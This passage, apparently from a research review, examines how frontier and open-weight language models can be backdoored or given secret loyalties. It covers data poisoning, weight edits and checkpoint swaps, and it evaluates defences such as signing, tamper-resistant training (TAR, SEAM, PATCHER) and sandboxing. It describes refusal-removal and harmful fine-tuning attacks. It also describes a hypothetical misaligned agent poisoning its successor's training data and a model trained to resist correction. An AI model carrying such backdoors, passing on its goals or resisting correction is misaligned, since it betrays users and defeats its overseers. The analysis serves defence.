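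Both examples are crude sabotage, unlike a targeted edit. Lazarus replaces a few neurons' weights with other ordinary-looking numbers, so there are no zeros to find. The loss also barely changes. For text that the clean model would write, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence between the clean and edited models, which refined edits kept to about 0.002 on ordinary transcripts. A typical loss is 1 or 2, so nobody would notice that rise on a chart.

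Weight edits are much easier to detect when the developer has a trusted copy of the model, because comparing the files reveals even one changed weight, regardless of its effect on the loss. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums as a defense against an attacker who replaces the whole model with a corrupted one. Someone who downloads a modified checkpoint from a stranger often has no trusted copy or checksum and has to rely on statistical clues, which Opus missed in two of every five edited files.

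## Defences against each route

A developer who can't rely on detecting corruption afterwards has to make it harder to introduce. Most defences block only one step. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences built for one phase of fine-tuning against attacks from another and found that few worked.

| Defence | Step it blocks | Main cost | What it misses |
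|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for web datasets | Swapping content after someone compiled the list | Pages that changed innocently | Text that was bad from the start |
| Deduplication and filters | Planted text entering the corpus | Clean text lost by mistake | Varied, well-written poison |
| Review and separation of duties | Bad examples entering post-training | Staff time and speed | Harmless-looking data, collusion |
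| Screening by fine-tuning services | Customers removing safeguards | Honest customers turned away | Examples that do harm only together |
| Signed checkpoints | Edits and swaps after signing | Managing keys | Anything already in the weights |
| Tamper-resistant training | Removal of safeguards from downloaded models | Ability and computing time | Longer or different attacks |
| Limits on agents | The payload taking effect | Less useful agents | Harm within permitted output |

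### Choosing and cleaning the corpus

The simplest defence is to leave out risky sources. A developer could strip the comments from every web page, which would close the route that Graf and colleagues studied. But the model would lose the practical knowledge in forum answers and discussions of code, and attackers could still publish on their own pages.

Carlini and colleagues proposed low-overhead defences against both of their attacks. Hashes stop the expired-domain attack, but they also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image or a corrected typo, so a list of addresses loses more good data as it ages. To defend against well-timed Wikipedia edits, a snapshot could save the newest version of each article that has gone unchallenged for, say, three days, instead of the live version. The text would be slightly out of date, and vandalism that no editor notices would still get in.

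Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication, which removes repeated documents, to their pipeline, but it did not change how many planted comments survived. This is probably because each comment was on a different page, so no two whole documents matched. Comparing paragraphs instead would catch exact copies, but an attacker could use a language model to reword a comment thousands of times for very little money.

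Quality filters mostly test style, so a developer could also check whether a text is correct. This is easier for code than for prose, because software can run the code against tests. But many snippets on the web have no tests or can't run on their own, and code with a security hole can pass every test of whether it works.

Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can also test a text against any publicly released filter before posting it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work among teams so that few insiders know the whole pipeline. One team might look for spam, for example, and another for hidden messages. They acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and would give those few insiders more power. Secrecy also conflicts with the practice of fully open projects, which publish their methods so that outsiders can inspect them.

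An insider could also weaken the filter itself. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary tests, in which staff feed known bad documents into the filter and count how many it catches. If a filter that normally catches 990 of 1,000 catches only 900, somebody may have tampered with it.

Provenance records help to limit how long poisoned data stays in use, though they don't keep it out. If the developer has stored the address, date and processing history of every document, investigators who find one poisoned page can use the records to find others from the same source, and staff can delete them all before the next training run. At 200 bytes per document, records for 100 billion documents would take up 20 terabytes, which costs little to store compared with the cost of training. For text written by a model, the record should name the model, because subliminal learning works best between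 closely related models.

### People who supply later data

The Phantom Transfer experiments showed that reviewers can miss post-training data that looks innocent, so it helps to control who can add data as well as what they add. Souly's team planted a backdoor with 50 to 90 examples. If a developer accepted at most 20 examples on any one subject from each contributor, an attacker who needed 90 would have to control at least five contributors. Such a cap is hard to apply in narrow fields, where a few experts may write most of the data.

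Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. One employee might write or buy the examples, another approve them and a third start the training run. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and recomputing the data's hashes from time to time. These measures stop someone from secretly adding examples after the review. They don't help if the reviewers approved bad examples or if the people involved are working together.

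Data from outside companies is a particular problem because the developer can't supervise the people who write it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine it more closely and call for research into how a supplier could credibly vouch for its data, for example with a record of everyone who handled it. Reviewers should also check the code that grades reinforcement-learning tasks, since a loophole there can do as much damage as bad examples.

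### What a fine-tuning service can check

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into those that strengthen the model before release, those that constrain fine-tuning and those that repair the model afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can use all three, but a publisher of open weights can use only the first.

Fine-tuning services usually start by screening the customer's data. Hossain and colleagues cite several attacks in which researchers got harmful data past this screening, either by mixing a little of it into a harmless dataset or by disguising it. A screen that checks examples one at a time can't detect a pattern that exists only across the whole set. Stricter screening would also block honest customers, such as security firms and hospitals, whose ordinary data mentions attacks or poisons.

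Testing the tuned model catches some of what the data screen misses, if the tester checks for the right behaviour and no trigger hides it. The provider should test every model, including those trained on harmless data, because Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Since the tuned model still runs on the provider's servers, the provider can also filter its answers, monitor how the customer uses it and close the account.

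### How a signed checkpoint works

Signing protects stored weights against later changes. Several companies and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, have developed a common format for it, which OpenSSF describes as a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced free software that can sign models of any size and file type. By NVIDIA's account of the format, one signature covers all of a model's files. A check works as follows:

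1. When training ends, the developer's software computes a hash of each file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and even a tiny change gives a completely different result. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3.
2. The software lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact list.
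3. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If anything differs, it refuses to load the model.

Suppose an intruder makes a Lazarus edit a week after signing. The edit changes only a few neurons, but the file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest, so the server rejects the file. Replacing the hash in the manifest wouldn't help the intruder, because that would invalidate the signature.

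If a model learns a backdoor from planted web pages before the developer signs it, the developer computes the hash from weights that already contain the backdoor, and every later check succeeds. The same happens if an insider edits the checkpoint before signing. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing leaves some questions about a model unanswered.

Signing the whole bundle protects files that a hash of the weights alone might not cover, such as the prompt template that attackers altered in the five malicious models in the malspark scan. Google pointed out that signing would also expose attacks like PoisonGPT, Mithril Security's demonstration with an edited model, because a doctored copy would either fail the check or be traceable to its signer. The risk of being traced deters a company more than a stranger with a throwaway account, who can validly sign a corrupted model.

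Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hashes, so the original signature can't verify the modified copy. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, treats signing as a first step towards tamper-proof records about models. With such records, someone who compresses a model could sign a statement of which original they used and what they did to it. A user could then trace the copy back to the developer through these statements, but would still have to trust each signer to be honest.

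Checking a 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second would take one processor core only about 17 minutes, and many cores can share the work. But few users are protected if they have to remember to run the check, so Google planned to build it into the functions that save and load models. A check at loading misses later changes in memory, such as flipped bits. For hosted models, Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware channel that an intruder on the server can't fake.

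### Approving a file that nobody can read

Access control reduces how many people can edit a checkpoint before signing. Few employees need permission to overwrite one, and the developer can log every use of that permission. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each deployment and an independent check to confirm that the deployed file is the approved one.

Approving weights is harder than approving software. A programmer can check a colleague's code changes by reading them, but nobody can spot a few thousand wrong numbers in 2 terabytes of weights that way. A second person's approval therefore means little unless the file comes with evidence of how the developer produced it, including the data, code and earlier checkpoint used in training.

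For complete evidence, Banerjee and Aarne consider storing the weights, gradients and optimiser state at every training step, but concede that storage would be a bottleneck. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes per step, or 1.6 million terabytes for 100,000 steps.

A less demanding option is to keep occasional checkpoints and have auditors repeat some of the training between them. If they repeated a random 1% of the stretches between checkpoints, they would have only a 1% chance of repeating the stretch in which an insider made an edit. Repeated runs also seldom match exactly, because graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The auditors would have to allow small differences, and a careful edit might be small enough to pass. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training runs that give identical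 results each time.

All of these controls slow people down. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to prevent adoption unless someone makes the controls easier to use. Senior executives may also be able to override them.

### Training a model to resist tampering

None of these controls applies once anyone can download the weights, so developers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive further training. These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by keeping a model refusing harmful requests, so they do little against hidden corruption. For example, they wouldn't stop a redistributor from training a coding model to add a malicious line to ordinary programs.

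The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) set it out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, training minimises

average over attacks a of L_refuse(a(θ)) + λ × L_keep(θ).

Here θ is the weights that the developer will release, and a(θ) is what they become after a simulated attack. L_refuse is low if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to answer harmfully. L_keep is low if the unattacked model handles ordinary text as well as it used to, and λ sets how much L_keep counts.

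A developer can try to make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning by simulating the attack during training. At each step, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how harmful it has become, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would have less effect. This takes a lot of computation because every adjustment requires a new simulated attack.

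Another method, SEAM, lets the attack succeed but makes it ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small training step changes the weights by −η g_h, which changes the ordinary loss by about

−η × (g_h · g_b).

SEAM trains the model until the gradients of the ordinary loss and the attacker's loss point in opposite directions, so fine-tuning that lowers the attacker's loss raises the ordinary loss. If the method works, the attacker ends up with a model that complies with every request but performs poorly.

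### Twenty-one models, nine attacks

TamperBench tests whether such safeguards withstand attack. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had already hardened against tampering. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal vectors while it ran.

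For each pair of model and attack, the researchers searched 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost the knowledge to answer well is of little use to an attacker. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly they comply.

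For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Combining harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak was the most effective type of attack, giving the highest score on 14 models. Tampering doesn't account for all of the harm, because some models were already poorly protected. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering. In smaller tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

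TAR did best among the hardened models, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without the defence, but it also cut MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Few developers would accept that trade-off. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

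The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With well-chosen settings, the Booster defence reduced one model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Someone who has downloaded a model has no reason to stop at 64 steps, but a fine-tuning service can limit how long its customers train. These defences might therefore be more useful to fine-tuning services than to publishers of open weights, although researchers mostly design them for the publishers.

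### Longer training and simpler attacks

Two papers from May 2026 help explain the failures. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and found that each makes narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model against small disturbances, and others scramble its internal representation of harmful text. TAR and similar methods simulate a short attack, while SEAM and similar methods make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behaviour. But the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the released model, and nothing maintains the protection after release.

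A short test can make a defence look stronger than it is, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a defence surrounds the released model with a nearly flat region, one unit wide, where the harmful loss has a slope of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step moves the weights 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 units, so crossing the region takes 1,000 steps. Beyond it the slope is 1, and ten more steps cover another unit. A researcher who stopped after 500 steps would report excellent protection, even though an attacker could break the defence in 1,010. Zloczower and colleagues describe this as one possible mechanism, which they have not established for every defence.

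They tested the prediction by applying six defences to four models with 7 billion or 8 billion weights and attacking each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples, passing through the full set three times. Every defended model was more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. For Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the attack, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

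Even a slight rise in the harmfulness score counted as "more harmful at the end", and the smallest increase was only 0.022. The clearest exception was the VAA defence on the Zephyr model, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. That model had already lost much of its ability, scoring 0.425 on a general test where the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 and guessing would give roughly 0.25. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and they can't say whether VAA would withstand an even longer one.

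Kuo and colleagues found that an attacker may not need to train the model. They applied the defences TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried two older attacks, removing the refusal direction from the weights and writing the start of the model's answer. Removing the refusal direction worked far better. On three sets of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate against SEAM from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%. TAR held up better, with rates of 26% and 62% on two of the sets. On the third, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test.

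These rates count a request as a success if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, which overstates the attack's effectiveness. But ten variations chosen in advance did almost as well against SEAM, with success rates of 70% to 96%. Both defences fail because they teach the model to refuse but leave its knowledge of harmful subjects largely in place, so anything that switches off refusal gives access to that knowledge. Kuo and colleagues added the refusal-removal attack to the training objective, but this lowered the success rates of these attacks by only 10% to 20%.

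### PATCHER's reply

If short simulated attacks give short-lived protection, the obvious answer is to simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER that makes this affordable. It runs a simulated attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights as an attack vector δ, and then trains the model to minimise

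α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ).

L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α is set to 0.5, so the model has to answer safely both with and without the attack added to its weights. PATCHER uses the same δ for 1,000 training steps before computing a new one. This takes 4,500 attack steps over 15 rounds, compared with 4.5 million if it computed a new attack for each of the 15,000 training steps. Training took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours with the two parts running in parallel, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training.

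The table shows how often the attacked models gave harmful answers to requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. BeaverTails was the only dataset PATCHER had trained against, and that training used different examples.

| Model | Attacker's training data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
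| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Llama3-8B | BeaverTails | 90.7% | 56.4% |

The defence provides some protection, but not consistently. It provides almost no protection in one case with unfamiliar data, and the attack still succeeds more than half the time on the larger model. The protection also weakens as the attacker's dataset grows.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. The main results use one language model, Qwen3-Max, as the judge. When the attacker used BeaverTails, the average rate of harmful answers over three sets of requests was 51% with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER, a reduction of about three fifths. Four other judges scored the same experiment and also ranked PATCHER first, but their rates were only 14% to 22% for ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% for PATCHER, a reduction of about a quarter.

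The standard test attack was also mild compared with Zloczower and colleagues' attacks. It trained the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 harmless ones, so the model saw harmful examples about 1,600 times, compared with 27,000 times in their attacks. The two aren't directly comparable, because the test attack updated every weight while theirs used LoRA. Still, PATCHER needs to withstand longer attacks by outsiders before anyone treats it as a lasting safeguard. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

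### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model doesn't learn it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Some models trained on filtered data resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, because the attacker had to teach the subject from scratch rather than just remove a habit of refusing.

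Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain good training data on the subject. A user can also put a textbook in the prompt. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant text, so filtering is a weaker defence for agents that can search the web.

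Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but to work poorly for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. One attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models had little effect. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so removing it would hurt both. Filtering also doesn't prevent backdoors, because a coding agent that runs a malicious command uses only skills that its developer wants it to have.

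### Limits on what an agent may do

Because any of these defences can fail, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend treating a deployed model as possibly corrupted. They suggest giving it narrow tasks, running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and monitoring what it does. These measures work the same way whichever route the attacker used. The backdoor that Hu's team planted makes an agent download and run a program. If the sandbox can reach only approved addresses, the download fails, whether the command came from a web page or an edited neuron.

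Limiting which internet addresses an agent can reach makes it less useful. Programmers constantly install software from the internet, so somebody has to approve a long list of addresses, and an attacker may be able to put the malicious program on one of them. Asking a person to confirm risky actions helps only as long as that person reads the requests. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan, but a Lazarus edit forces the model to output the command without planning it.

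Permission limits also can't stop harm done through the agent's normal work. A model needs no network access to tilt its advice towards one company or government. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds subtle security flaws only to American software, rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose one change in 1,000 normally contains such a flaw and the backdoor raises the rate to 1.2 in 1,000. An investigator who already knew the trigger would have to examine about 430,000 changes made with it and as many made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

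Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work. A second model could catch flaws that the first inserted on purpose, as long as the same attacker hasn't corrupted both. That assumption is reasonable if an insider edited one company's checkpoint, but weaker if the poison came from a web archive that both companies used.

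## Which route matters most for frontier developers

Developers of the largest models can't give every route equal attention, and researchers disagree about which deserves the most.

### Rival rankings

Banerjee and Aarne put poisoned training data first, whether in the pretraining corpus or in post-training. Outsiders can poison pretraining data without breaking into anything, but they can't control whether their text survives filtering or has the effect they want. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray". Corrupting post-training data usually takes an insider, and they expect insiders to succeed more often. An insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it, and companies may vet their private data less strictly than text from the web.

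They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to notice them. The exception is a swap, in which the attacker replaces a whole checkpoint with a model corrupted elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues worry more about weight edits. They urge developers of private models to guard against employees who can write to the weights before deployment, because changing a few neurons takes little effort and can let the attacker do anything the agent has permission to do.

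Researchers who study pretraining emphasise the threat from outsiders. Anthropic presented the 250-document result as a challenge to the assumption that larger models require proportionally more poisoned data. If the required amount stays the same, a growing corpus only gives outsiders more places to plant it. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, and they warn that further scaling may make models more vulnerable.

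These rankings differ partly because they start from different questions. Hu's team considers what an attacker with no access can do, Zeng's team considers what one with write access can do, and Banerjee and Aarne give most weight to what would escape detection. Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning about edits is weak, because a careful edit needn't leave visible traces in the loss or the benchmark scores, although comparing the model with a trusted copy does expose it. Weight editing therefore deserves a low priority only at a company that already makes this comparison whenever it loads a model. Elsewhere, it may be the easiest attack available to an insider.

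### What Anthropic has disclosed

In its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" (quoted in NDTV, 2026).

Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month explains part of the difficulty. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, had spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6. The company thought they would probably have found misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but not goals that appeared only in contexts they hadn't studied. A backdoor is similarly hard to find because it changes the model's behavior only when its trigger is present.

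The report also warns that Anthropic's safeguards could work less well if a competent person had poisoned the model. The poisoned data could contain detailed instructions, including how several copies of the model should coordinate. Anthropic doubts that these instructions would help much, because the model would still have to adapt to events the attacker hadn't foreseen.

The report describes the weights as protected from "some forms of insider risk", which falls well short of protection from insiders in general. Limits on outgoing data make the weights harder to steal but do little to stop someone from changing them in place. Inside the company, a person must also review code before it enters the shared codebase, and an automated monitor checks at least 10% of most users' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

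Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions from "very low but not negligible" in February to low in August. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 keeps the August rating and attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change is not evidence that poisoning has become more likely. The ratings also concern what a model might do, which makes them little help in estimating how likely an employee is to corrupt one.

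Anthropic comes up often in this discussion partly because it has disclosed so much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### What write access requires

The most detailed public guide to protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels:

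| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that also bear on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access control and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage; logs protected by hardware; four independent layers |
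| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secured unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5.

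RAND wrote these levels to prevent theft, and some of the measures don't work against tampering. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store. If the limit were 1 gigabyte an hour, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. That limit wouldn't stop a Lazarus edit, which writes data into the store and changes only about 170 kilobytes. Requiring approval from several people is more useful, because it applies to writing as well as reading.

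A disadvantage of tampering is that it leaves evidence in the model file for as long as the company uses it, whereas a thief has to succeed only once and the victim can't undo the theft. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that training changes the weights constantly, so there is no fixed hash to check against until training ends. An insider's best opportunity is therefore before the developer signs the finished checkpoint.

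RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and safeguards against both tampering with the weights and stealing them. Such a facility could keep intruders away from a finished model, but it would also preserve any backdoor the model had learned before it arrived.

Even organisations that spend heavily on security get broken into. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches. The breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

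An intruder who gets into a developer's systems still needs write access to the checkpoint to edit the model. RAND advises developers to assume, from security level 3 (SL3) upwards, that attackers already have some unexpected access, which is one reason it recommends several independent layers of defence.

### Six attackers

No experiment compares the people and systems that might corrupt a frontier model, so the table rests on judgement.

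| Attacker | Cheapest route | Most sophisticated corruption it could plausibly install |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous outsider | Data poisoning through public web pages | A fixed backdoor or a biased belief |
| Data contractor | Fine-tuning tampering through assigned work | A fixed backdoor |
| Engineer | Fine-tuning tampering or direct weight editing, depending on the job | A narrow secret loyalty |
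| Executive | Fine-tuning tampering through an authorised training run | A broad secret loyalty |
| State | A recruit's access to data or weights | A broad secret loyalty |
| Misaligned AI agent | Fine-tuning tampering with its successor's data | Its own goals |

### Outsiders and contractors

An outsider needs no accomplice and can keep trying for years, but can't test the attack on the real training pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to favour this route, crudely poisoning public datasets, because their money and skills are limited. They think such groups are moderately likely to try and less likely than states to succeed.

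They don't treat financially motivated criminals as a leading threat because they think ransomware and data theft pay better. That is reasonable for frontier models but less convincing for downloaded ones, since criminals have already attached malware to "uncensored" models on Hugging Face.

Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that pretraining poison could instil a sophisticated secret loyalty, because this may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. A critic quoted in the discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* thinks loyalty is easier to instil, because a model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party are and roughly what they want. In the critic's example, a short prompt could instruct the model to serve the party whenever someone mentions bluebells.

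The critic is right that an attacker wouldn't have to teach the model about its principal. But planted text would still have to change the model's disposition, and that change would have to survive months of other training. A prompt doesn't have to do either, because it is present in every conversation it affects. Nobody has demonstrated a secret loyalty planted through pretraining data alone.

Contractors have a much more direct route, and recent evidence suggests that contractor jobs aren't hard to get. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

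Separately, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They took no weights, and The Next Web reports no poisoned data in either case. Still, many of these people hold the kind of job that would let someone submit poisoned data.

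They generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. The 50 to 90 examples that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo would be 2% to 3% of the average person's output. This comparison is rough because many exchanges probably never become training examples and a frontier model may react differently.

A contractor would find it much harder to plant a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models on 60,237 conversations, about 23 times the average contractor's output. Nobody has established how few conversations would be enough, but the contractor would also have to teach the model when to hide the loyalty, without seeing the rest of the training data or the trained model.

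### Engineers and executives

An engineer's easiest route depends on what their job already lets them change. Someone who prepares post-training data can add bad examples, and an authorised training run then produces a corrupted model with a valid hash. Someone who manages checkpoints can edit one before it is signed. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers often have this hands-on access and attract less attention than executives do.

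Computing power is unlikely to stop an engineer from training a narrow secret loyalty into the model. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up 500 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of four Nvidia H200 processors. A low-rank adapter's own weights need little more, though the training run also needs working memory. This would be a small job at a frontier developer. The engineer would have more difficulty hiding it from colleagues and getting the model through the final evaluations.

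The timing of an attack also matters. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee imagines a year-long training run. An attacker who inserts a loyalty in month nine has to make it survive three more months, perhaps by also training the model to resist correction. An attacker who acts at the end avoids this problem, but developers keep updating frontier models after release, so nobody can be sure which training run will be the last.

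The main deterrent is prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers insiders who work for a foreign government. Other cases would probably fall under computer-fraud law, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has applied it to an employee who corrupted a model through legitimate access.

An executive may not have to break any access rule, because they can order a training run for an apparently legitimate reason and may be able to waive the controls that would expose its purpose. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for abuse of concentrated corporate power. The precedent is particularly apt because the cars' software detected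 official tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted.

Executives seldom prepare data or run training jobs, so an executive who wanted to corrupt a model would need help from staff, who might refuse or tell others. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that automated AI researchers will remove this obstacle by doing the work instead. The paper adds that this could also help defenders, because the attacker would have to describe the job in fairly plain language, and the company could monitor requests to its AI researchers.

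That defence works better against engineers than against senior executives, who can bypass monitoring, according to the essay. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends "zero-trust" control of the training pipeline for everyone, including executives, so that seniority alone doesn't give anyone access.

Banerjee thinks defenders also have an advantage because few people are plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and company leaders, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Testing a model for loyalty to 25 people is feasible, but auditors would still have to guess what activates it.

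### States and AI agents

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have strong motives, large budgets and experience of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. A state's easiest route is probably to recruit someone who already has access at the developer or one of its data suppliers. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, several states are likely to have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI research is automated.

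A state could also combine two routes. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers who work on pretraining, use them to study the company's data filters, and then flood public code repositories with poison that passes those filters. The operatives never have to change anything on the company's systems. They use the break-in to learn what will survive filtering, and not knowing this is an ordinary outsider's worst problem.

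A state that wants to give a model a broad secret loyalty would do better to steal the weights, spend weeks training a corrupted copy at home and swap it for the original. It would have to move terabytes out and back in unnoticed and then defeat the hash check, which would take the kind of operation that SL5 is meant to stop. States also risk retaliation if investigators trace the attack to them, so they have reason to prefer methods that look like someone else's work.

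A misaligned AI agent may have the easiest access, because developers increasingly use their models to write code and training data for the next ones. METR (2026), a research organisation, reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and lists "poisoning the training data of future models" among the report's eight risk pathways. Anthropic kept this pathway in its later risk report on Mythos Preview. Such an agent could try to pass on its goals, and subliminal learning might let it do so through data that looks harmless.

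In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to get away with this sort of sabotage. It didn't expect to give the model more access than a single employee has without adding safeguards, and copies of the model could coordinate only through plain text that people or monitors might read. A handful of clear sabotage attempts could also lead the company to withdraw the model. But the opportunity for sabotage has grown. By August, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code entering Anthropic's production codebases.

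Outsiders have little information about how far such an agent could get. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic for not fully explaining which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and asked whether the three incidents the company found in a review of 141,006 runs were the only ones.

For a closed developer, post-training deserves the most protection. It is the easiest place to attack for contractors, executives, AI agents, many engineers and the recruits of foreign states. It also gives an attacker far more control over what the model learns than web text does. Stored checkpoints rank second, below post-training, because few people can write to them and the developer can check them easily. Poisoned web text ranks last because, although it has the most potential attackers, on present evidence they could achieve the least.

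### People who download a model

The routes rank differently for users of open-weight models. Someone who installs the developer's official release and checks its signature is still exposed to anything that went wrong during training, just as a customer of a closed model is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that open weights allow more independent analysis but "do not certify benign training".

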